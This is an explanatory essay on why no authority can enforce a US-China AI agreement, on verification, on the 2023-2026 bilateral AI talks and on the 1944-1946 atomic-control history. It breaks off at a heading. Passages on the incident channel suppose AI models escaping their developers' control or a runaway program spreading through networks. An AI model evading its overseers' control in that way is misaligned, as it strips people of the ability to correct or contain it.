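# AI agreements between the United States and China: enforcement, verification and persuasion

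## Why no authority can make a state keep an AI agreement

In an AI agreement, the United States and China would promise to limit, or at least disclose, some of what they do with artificial intelligence. The agreement might cap the size of the systems companies may build, keep AI away from the launch of nuclear weapons, or require each side to warn the other about accidents. The two countries build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and their governments have discussed the subject since 2023. Each has reason to worry that the other would sign an agreement and then secretly break it.

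Inside a country, courts and police deal with broken contracts, but no equivalent authority exists above countries. The United Nations Charter is based on the "sovereign equality" of all members, and a state takes on a treaty duty only by consenting to it. Enforcement means penalizing a state for breaking an agreement or compelling it to comply. Verification means checking whether a state is doing what it agreed to do. An inspectorate can therefore be very good at detecting breaches and still have no means of enforcement.

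### The Security Council and the World Court

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to a world enforcer. Under the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can determine that a threat to peace exists, order members to cut trade, transport and diplomatic ties with the offender, and turn to military force if those measures fall short. In principle, it could use these powers against a state whose breach of an AI treaty frightened other states.

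The UN Security Council cannot impose sanctions or authorize force against any of its five permanent members if that member objects. The Council has fifteen members, and a decision on substance needs nine votes, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it by voting against. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is voting on peaceful settlement, not on sanctions or force. If the United States accused China of secretly building a forbidden AI system, China could veto sanctions against itself, and the United States could do the same if China accused it. Either could also block its own expulsion from the UN, which requires the Council's recommendation. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but on such matters the Assembly can only make recommendations. In 1946 the United States proposed an atomic authority whose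 punishments could not be vetoed, but the plan failed.

Diplomats have since found a partial way around the Security Council veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off, so a veto could only help the complainant. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025, but Russia and China declared the move legally void. A permanent member would also have to agree in advance to any such clause that applied to itself, so enforcement would still depend on its consent.

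The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a legal dispute between states only if they have consented. A state can consent in advance to all such disputes by filing a declaration. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 states that have done so, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council among them. China told the UN in December 1972 that it did not recognise the previous Chinese government's declaration. The United States gave notice in October 1985 that it was ending its own declaration, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for armed rebels.

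A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction through a clause in a single treaty, and an AI agreement could include one. *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*, an editorial comment on the American withdrawal, notes that the State Department promised to keep taking part in cases under treaties with such clauses. But to have a judgment enforced, the winning state must go to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so after winning its case against the United States in June 1986, and the United States vetoed the resolution calling for compliance. China responded similarly in 2016, calling an arbitration tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea null and void.

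### Inspectors who can only report: the IAEA and North Korea

People who want an international regulator for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers renounces nuclear weapons. A state first declares what nuclear material and facilities it has. The agency then checks that declaration by on-site inspection (visits by foreign or international inspectors to facilities named in an agreement). The United States and China are among the five exceptions, and they admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they volunteer.

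If a state's declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) turns out to be false, the agency can do little more than withhold its own technical help. Its 35-member Board of Governors must report the breach to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's Statute leaves enforcement to the Council, which it describes as the organ with "the main responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) counted six findings of non-compliance up to that year.

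Iran is a current example of this procedure. In September 2026 the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, and Russia and China, which can veto Security Council resolutions, cast two of the three votes against (The Express Tribune, 2026). Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed (Al-Monitor, 2026). By November Iranian lawmakers were debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

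North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes the dispute that followed. The plutonium and nuclear waste that North Korea had declared did not match the agency's own analysis, which suggested that the country had more plutonium than it admitted. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection. North Korea refused again, then announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply on 11 May.

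So verification had succeeded within about a year, but the Security Council had only made a request. A bargain did change North Korea's conduct. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, the United States promised to arrange two modern reactors and supplies of fuel oil in return for a freeze on the North's nuclear activities. IAEA staff stayed on site to monitor the freeze. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) judges that the freeze held and that North Korea produced no plutonium while it lasted. The bargain broke down in late 2002, after American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a separate programme for enriching uranium (it later denied this). The oil shipments stopped. North Korea cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras, and on 27 December ordered the inspectors out.

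North Korea left the NPT on 10 January 2003 and could cite Article X of the treaty. The article lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea had suspended its 1993 notice shortly before the three months ran out, and in 2003 it lifted the suspension and treated the exit as immediate. When the IAEA board referred the case to the UN Security Council again that February, the state news agency, KCNA (2003), replied that the country no longer had any legal relation with the IAEA.

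Governments then faced an awkward choice, as the International Peace Institute explains. Doing nothing would suggest that a state may build up a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, but punishing the exit would penalise a state for using a right that the treaty gives it. The Council first imposed sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006, nearly four years after its withdrawal. More rounds followed, ten by China's count. In May 2022 the United States proposed another, after a series of long-range missile launches. Thirteen of the 15 members supported it, but China and Russia vetoed it, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Tightening Sanctions Regime* (2022) records. DW's *China, Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) described the vote as the Council's first split over North Korea since the sanctions began.

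IAEA inspectors have been out of North Korea since 2009, and the agency now monitors the country mainly by satellite. States also do their own monitoring with satellites and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means. Satellite images are detailed enough to show the IAEA that the exterior of a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon was finished by late October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). But the agency has no way to stop the construction, even though North Korea is a small, poor country with no Security Council veto and is under some of the harshest sanctions the Council has ever imposed.

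### The bodies that deal with AI

International institutions for AI have much less power than the IAEA. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel assesses evidence, but it has no inspectors and its findings are not binding. It may still be useful, because two governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on a remedy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* suggests that the panel's value may lie in providing a shared body of evidence, if it can stay both independent and politically acceptable.

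At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. The session ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, but it created no duties. President Trump has also rejected global rules for AI.

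The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty with legal force for states that ratify it. The United States signed it that month but has not ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations. The convention does not cover national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and exempts most research on systems not yet in use. It may help protect human rights, but it leaves out nearly everything that Washington and Beijing fear from each other. Parties report on their own conduct to a conference of the parties.

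### What holds agreements together

States keep many agreements that nobody can force them to keep, often out of reciprocity. Each side observes the limit because the other does, and the law of treaties allows a state to suspend a treaty that its partner has seriously breached. The threat of losing the other side's restraint discourages violations, as courts do within a country.

The parties to an agreement can add their own penalties. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel decides whether a member has broken the trade rules, but the organisation collects no fines. If the loser does not comply, the winner may raise tariffs against it, up to roughly the value of the harm. This organised retaliation depends on large members tolerating the WTO's role in judging disputes. Since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases, because the United States blocked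 new appointments, and a government that loses a case can now stall it by appealing.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade more cleverly. Its members agreed to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. Outsiders therefore lost customers and suppliers, and as membership grew, staying out cost more than joining. Every UN member state eventually joined. It helped that industry had substitutes and that richer countries paid part of the poorer ones' costs. The obvious counterpart for AI is the supply of advanced chips, which very few firms can make. But Washington has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so it has already used part of that threat, and China has leverage of its own through its supply of rare-earth metals.

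Concern for reputation is a weaker restraint between rivals. A government that cheats may find fewer partners later, but rivals that already expect the worst of each other have less to lose. Withdrawal clauses also give states a way out, and North Korea used the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. But many states would not sign a treaty they could never leave, and a notice period warns the other parties. Whether three months is enough warning depends on how much a state can do in that time.

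### How soon a breach must come to light

Game theory formalizes this reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both hold back. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use it to explain why states without verification may be unable to reach deals they both want. Each side does better by cheating if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly, the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter cheating, and one can calculate how strongly.

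Count time in periods of equal length, say months, and give one side's payoffs in each period as follows:

- R is what it gets while both sides keep the agreement.
- T is what it gets while it cheats and the other side, unaware, still complies. T is larger than R.
- P is what it gets after the agreement has collapsed. P is smaller than R.
- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a gain of 10 next month is worth 9 today.
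- k is the number of periods it cheats before the other side finds out. Cooperation then ends for good.

A side that keeps the agreement for ever receives R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A side that cheats receives T for k periods and P ever after, which adds up to

T(1−δ^k)/(1−δ) + δ^k·P/(1−δ).

Restraint pays when the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T−P), and rearranging gives

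**δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

The numerator is the gain from cheating in each period, and the denominator is how much the cheater's payoff drops once the other side finds out. Since δ is below 1, the left side shrinks as k grows, so slower detection makes cheating more attractive.

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. The values of T, R and P are familiar from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh is 0.48, detection must come within six periods. Cheating for six periods is worth about 28.7 in total, less than the 30 from honesty, but cheating for seven is worth about 30.9.

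Raise the prize to T = 20 and leave the rest alone. The fraction becomes 17/19, about 0.895. One period passes, barely, at 0.9. Two periods give 0.81 and fail. A prize four times as large has cut the time available from six periods to one, and above T = 21 even discovery after a single period comes too late. Penalties work in the opposite direction, because they lower P:

| T (cheating) | P (after collapse) | Value that δ^k must reach | Latest detection at δ = 0.9 |
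|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 6 periods |
| 20 | 1 | 0.895 | 1 period |
| 5 | −5 | 0.20 | 15 periods |
| 20 | −5 | 0.68 | 3 periods |

When the condition holds for both sides, the agreement is self-enforcing, which means that each side keeps it without any outside authority because breaking it would leave that side worse off. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows T for an AI breach, and detectors in the model make no mistakes. A real detector has a false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports a breach when there is none. Under a rule of permanent retaliation, one false alarm would end an agreement that both sides were keeping. The threat of penalties must also be believable, which is harder to achieve because sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too.

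### When one breach is enough

A worse difficulty, and perhaps the decisive one for AI, is that the condition assumes a state caught cheating drops to P. If a short period of cheating instead gave a state a lead it never lost, its rival could no longer punish it. Its later payoff would be some value W, at least as large as R, whatever the rival did. The state would get T while cheating and W afterwards, neither of which is less than the R it would get from honesty, so no value of δ would make restraint the better choice.

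Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, might bring "decisive (and permanent) military advantages for the controlling state", though he says the likelihood is unknown. If the lead would last only a year or two, the ordinary condition applies with a large T. If it would be permanent, detection helps only if it comes before the work is finished and while the other side can still act.

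How long the work takes depends on computing, which requires some definitions. Training builds or changes an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Both use compute, the computing power needed to build or run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. They often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

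An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, though a large run might achieve only 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on ten thousand chips and about 29 days on a hundred thousand. If each period is a month, the larger cluster finishes within one period, which is all the time the T = 20 example allows. Once training ends, the weights fit on a few hard drives, and no inspector can be sure they have found every copy.

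### Does "no enforcer" mean "no agreement"?

An agreement can be worth making even if nobody can enforce it. The United States and the Soviet Union both had vetoes in the UN Security Council, yet in 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's work. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make that treaty possible. It lasted three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian missile that broke the limits. North Korea, by contrast, faced an enforcer that did act, and it built the bomb anyway. It made no plutonium in the years when it stood to lose reactors and oil by doing so.

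The lack of an enforcer rules out any agreement that one side expects to profit from breaking before the other can respond. Many possible AI agreements may be of this kind. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, though they think five years of serious effort could change that.

Governments' beliefs about the technology can also rescue such an agreement, as faster detection and heavier penalties can. T is a government's estimate of what cheating would bring, which depends on those beliefs. A leadership that expects a forbidden system to deliver victory will set T very high. One that expects the system to escape its makers' control will set it low, perhaps below R, in which case the fraction in the condition turns negative and restraint is the better choice however slow the detection. Each government would still need some reason to think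 that the other had made the same calculation.

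## The US-China AI talks, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023, but their governments have not yet signed an agreement on it. The record consists mostly of readouts, which are accounts of a meeting that each government writes on its own. When the two readouts match, both governments have at least committed themselves in public. Several of the best-known results of these talks rest on only one side's account, and one of those rests on a television interview.

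### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry official in charge of relations with North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which had officials from several other bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator.

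According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, each government published a readout afterwards, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project. The Americans had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on China's AI industry. Two weeks later, Sun and Zhang's *Keeping the genie bottled* (2024) called the exchange professional and constructive and asked for regular meetings. The Biden administration held no second round. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes "modest".

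The choice of delegates may have been part of the trouble. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite the Geneva talks in urging both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. Such a delegation could both commit its government and judge whether the commitment means anything.

The first substantive result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022, and an American official had publicly asked China and Russia to match it less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting. The newsletter aisafetychina treats the Lima statement as a product of that meeting, which is plausible, although the idea was older.

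The statement probably required neither side to give up much, since neither is known to have wanted a computer to decide on nuclear war. It covers only the final decision, so AI could still filter the satellite data that warns of an attack, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust the AI's output. Outsiders cannot check whether either country keeps the promise, because both keep their launch procedures secret and satellite photographs cannot show whether a person or a computer gives an order.

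### Was there a pact in May 2026?

For two years after Geneva the governments held no formal talks on AI risk. The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted that his statement confirmed earlier remarks by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Some news aggregators have reported that Trump and Xi signed an "AI safety pact" in Beijing, but the official statements describe only an agreement to hold dialogue.

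According to aisafetychina, Bessent had named the upcoming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements. Diplomats also use "protocol" for a signed supplement to a treaty, which may have started the story of a pact. But both men were describing talks that had not started. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the summit produced few major new deals of any kind.

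In documents from the next summit, in September, both governments announced that they were setting up a dialogue to "exchange views" on AI. This also suggests that they had not signed an agreement on the substance four months earlier.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Economic officials prepared for the summit. At meetings in New York shortly beforehand, they discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). Bessent focused on creating a channel for these warnings, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

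Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own text as he left. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which commit in almost identical words to a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Because the texts match so closely, these are the firmest commitments in the record. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

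The two governments could not settle on a name for AI, however. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government continued to call it AI in its own text. The word hardly matters, but China did not act as if it had made the agreement the White House announced.

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. For the channel to be useful, a company would first have to notice that something had gone wrong with a model and tell its government. The government would then have to judge the matter serious enough to send a warning, and someone on the other side would have to receive it, understand it and act. The September texts cover only the channel itself. Berkowitz pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what a notice would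 contain. Public statements also do not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a more precise agreement, to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Both sides already knew what a nuclear detonation was. There is no such shared definition of an AI incident, although a 2025 California law requires large developers to report what it defines as critical safety incidents to the state.

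Chinese negotiators seem to have seen the gap. A person involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It describes three directions for the talks:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would work out what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
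- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and how to deal with a side that fails to report.
- **Widening the discussion.** China would take a full part, and more countries would be heard.

The provision on failure to report would be the hardest to carry out, because a government that sends an alert reveals to a rival that one of its country's models has failed, and perhaps how capable that model is. A government would have good reason to warn of a runaway program already spreading through both countries' networks, because it would want help. It would have much less reason to report a near miss inside a laboratory, which the other side might never discover.

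A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had set up a direct telephone link years earlier.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, shortly before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

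Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump argued that rules might slow innovation, while Xi called for humans to keep control of AI.

The United States could reject global rules and still make a private arrangement with China. But China wants the emphasis on global governance through the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo answered that China stood for the UN as the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). So the two governments may agree that some limits are needed and still disagree about who should set them.

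The most specific claim came a day later, and only from the US side. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI being super intelligence), and added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

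These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack by a swarm of drones that choose their own targets. The last version permits this because a human launched the operation, but the first forbids it because the drones made military decisions with nobody involved. Bessent also did not say whether "involved" means that a person must approve an action or only watch a screen.

The evidence for the understanding is Bessent's account. The presidents may well have said something like it, since Xi called for human control of AI. But human control of AI in general can mean as little as keeping an off switch, so Beijing could later deny making the narrower military promise without contradicting Xi's call.

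It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when it would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent" Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met in Shenzhen, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month, which suggests that the Shenzhen meeting was not the promised dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

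### Who speaks for each government

Mao's answer reflects confusion about who is in charge. China's Foreign Ministry announced the plan for an AI dialogue in May, and its Commerce Ministry announced in September that the first session had taken place. Neither ministry tests AI models. The internet regulator reviews chatbots before their public release, largely to check for forbidden content. In 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to deal with foreign AI safety institutes, but the association cannot inspect companies or make commitments for the state.

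The American side has a similar problem. The National Security Council and the State Department led the talks in 2024, and the Treasury leads them now. The government's main centre for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. It has the expertise to discuss testing with Chinese specialists, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. But it does not conduct diplomacy. If Bessent promises to exchange testing methods, Commerce Department staff will have to carry out most of the exchange.

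Neither country has a single body that can both evaluate a frontier model and negotiate about it. This matters most for the incident channel. An official who is warned that a Chinese model has escaped its developers' control must quickly find someone who can judge whether the warning is true, how far the model could spread and what to do. If that person works in another department and has never spoken to a Chinese counterpart, the warning may be much less useful.

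The military understanding has the same weakness, because neither Bessent nor China's Commerce Ministry commands the armed forces. The two presidents can give orders to their militaries, but defence officials would have to work out the details. A separate arrangement might suit them better. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The reported details of the memorandum do not mention AI.

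Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation with China could be slow and that California could go first in building trust and institutions. But the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California could set an example or exchange information but could not bind the United States.

### Chips stayed off the agenda and shaped the talks

Washington has tried to keep its controls on chip exports separate from talks about AI risk. Before the Geneva meeting, American officials said their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese delegation raised the restrictions anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the same separation for the new dialogue. They would confine it to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks and AI systems that fail unexpectedly, and leave out export controls and access to American models.

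Bessent defends the separation too. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Biden administration took a similar view. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Biden's former national security adviser writes that he worked hard to preserve the American lead and that intense competition makes diplomacy essential.

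On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Beijing would have noticed these restrictions when considering any American offer of cooperation. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which is in Nvidia's second tier, and that Chinese customers had ordered few of them as China tried to build its own supply. If so, an offer of more H200s would win few concessions from Beijing, which would presumably ask for something better.

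Specialists disagree about how chip export controls affect AI safety talks. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports two objections to the American approach. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group criticised a policy memo from the AI company Anthropic, arguing that publicly presenting Chinese progress as the product of illicit copying and loopholes would make technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening controls in return for an AI safety pact.

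The disagreement depends largely on why China wants to talk. If its leaders fear the technology itself, they have reason to discuss accidents regardless of chip sales. If they see the talks mainly as a way to get better chips, keeping chips off the agenda removes most of their reason to concede anything. The Shenzhen meeting is weak evidence for the first view. It went ahead despite the new restrictions, and both presidents sounded upbeat (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but China gave up very little there, and Xi had other reasons to welcome Trump.

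The talks also depend on trade for practical reasons. The AI dialogue began inside the trade consultations, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce fails, officials may lose the meetings where they have been discussing AI. The ministries involved also control trade restrictions that each country can use against the other. America's Commerce Department tests AI models and restricts chip exports, while China's Commerce Ministry reports on the AI talks and administers the controls on rare-earth metals. Both delegations would probably have these restrictions in mind even if nobody mentioned chips.

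### What is written down, and what anyone could check

In the table, "both" means that each government published its own account. None of the entries is a signed agreement.

| Commitment | Written down? | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold government talks on AI (November 2023) | Yes, by both | Yes. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. |
| Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control (November 2024) | Yes, by both | No. Launch procedures are secret. |
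| Hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (May 2026) | Yes, in a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement; Bessent also described it | Yes. Both governments reported steps towards it in September. |
| Hold the next round of the dialogue by, or in, November 2026 (September 2026) | Yes, by both | Yes, if either side announces the meeting. It was still due on 24 November. |
| Open a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes, by both, without defining an incident | In part. Each side can test the line, but neither can tell whether the other is hiding an incident. |
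| Exchange methods for testing models before release (November 2026) | Only as an expectation in Bessent's speech | Only by those taking part. |
| Keep AI under human control (November 2026) | Not as a joint commitment. Xi called for it in Shenzhen | No. The phrase sets no test. |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (November 2026) | No known text. Bessent described it on television | No. The wording varies, and an outsider cannot see who made a decision. |

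## Bohr's warning and the Baruch Plan, 1944 to 1946

In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr asked Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, that the bomb was coming. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, went much further, and far beyond anything that the United States and China have announced for AI. It would have created an atomic authority that owned the dangerous plants and could impose punishments that no country could veto.

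### Bohr's case for an early approach

Bohr, a Dane and one of the founders of atomic physics, escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. In England he learned how far the secret Anglo-American bomb project had advanced. He set out his argument in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945, and quoted them at length in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

Bohr saw that the Western lead would not last. The project had proved smaller than expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive, so any large industrial country would eventually be able to build bombs. An ordinary treaty could not prevent a secret race. Governments would have to open their major industrial and military enterprises to international control, and none would do that without a guarantee of its own security.

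Bohr wanted to raise the matter while the war still held the allies together and before the weapon was finished. The first conversation need not give away any secrets, since it would be enough to ask each government what it would do if physics that everyone knew in outline led to something that called for exceptional measures. The replies would be useful in themselves, because no government could judge the others' sincerity until it heard what they would concede. He warned that if the West waited until preparations for a race were far advanced, its offer might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

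This is a good argument for asking early, since little would have been lost by asking, but a weaker argument that Stalin would have agreed. Bohr thought that an understanding "could hardly fail to result". But an essay in The New York Review of Books says he knew that openness was out of character for the Soviet government, and wanted early consultation partly for that reason.

### Two refusals

Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Churchill wanted to keep the bomb in British and American hands, and he suspected that Bohr might leak secrets. President Roosevelt was friendlier when they met in August. Bohr left thinking he had made an impression, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that he mainly came across as a possible security risk.

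The two leaders settled the question in September at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb project, which the British code-named "tube alloys", and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. It also provided for the two countries to keep working together on atomic weapons after the war.

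Roosevelt's reasons are harder to establish. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who was helping Bohr, had raised worries with the president about the post-war handling of the project. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, attended a White House meeting a few days after the Hyde Park agreement. Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Roosevelt seems to have been at least as concerned that Frankfurter knew about the bomb as about the arms race.

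The secrecy protected much less than the two leaders supposed. Soviet intelligence had learned of the British work in 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, says that the Soviet Union drew on espionage there for its own secret programme. Stalin would therefore have learned little new about the bomb from an official approach, but he would have learned that his allies were willing to discuss it. Their silence gave him reason to think that they were not.

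Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory also tried to change the policy. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck warned that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust that an agreement would need. The committee suggested showing the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island instead. Four senior physicists who advised the government, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. A demonstration might also have alarmed Stalin as much as a surprise attack. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and that month Stalin launched a crash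 programme to build a Soviet bomb.

### Making the operation illegal, whatever the motive

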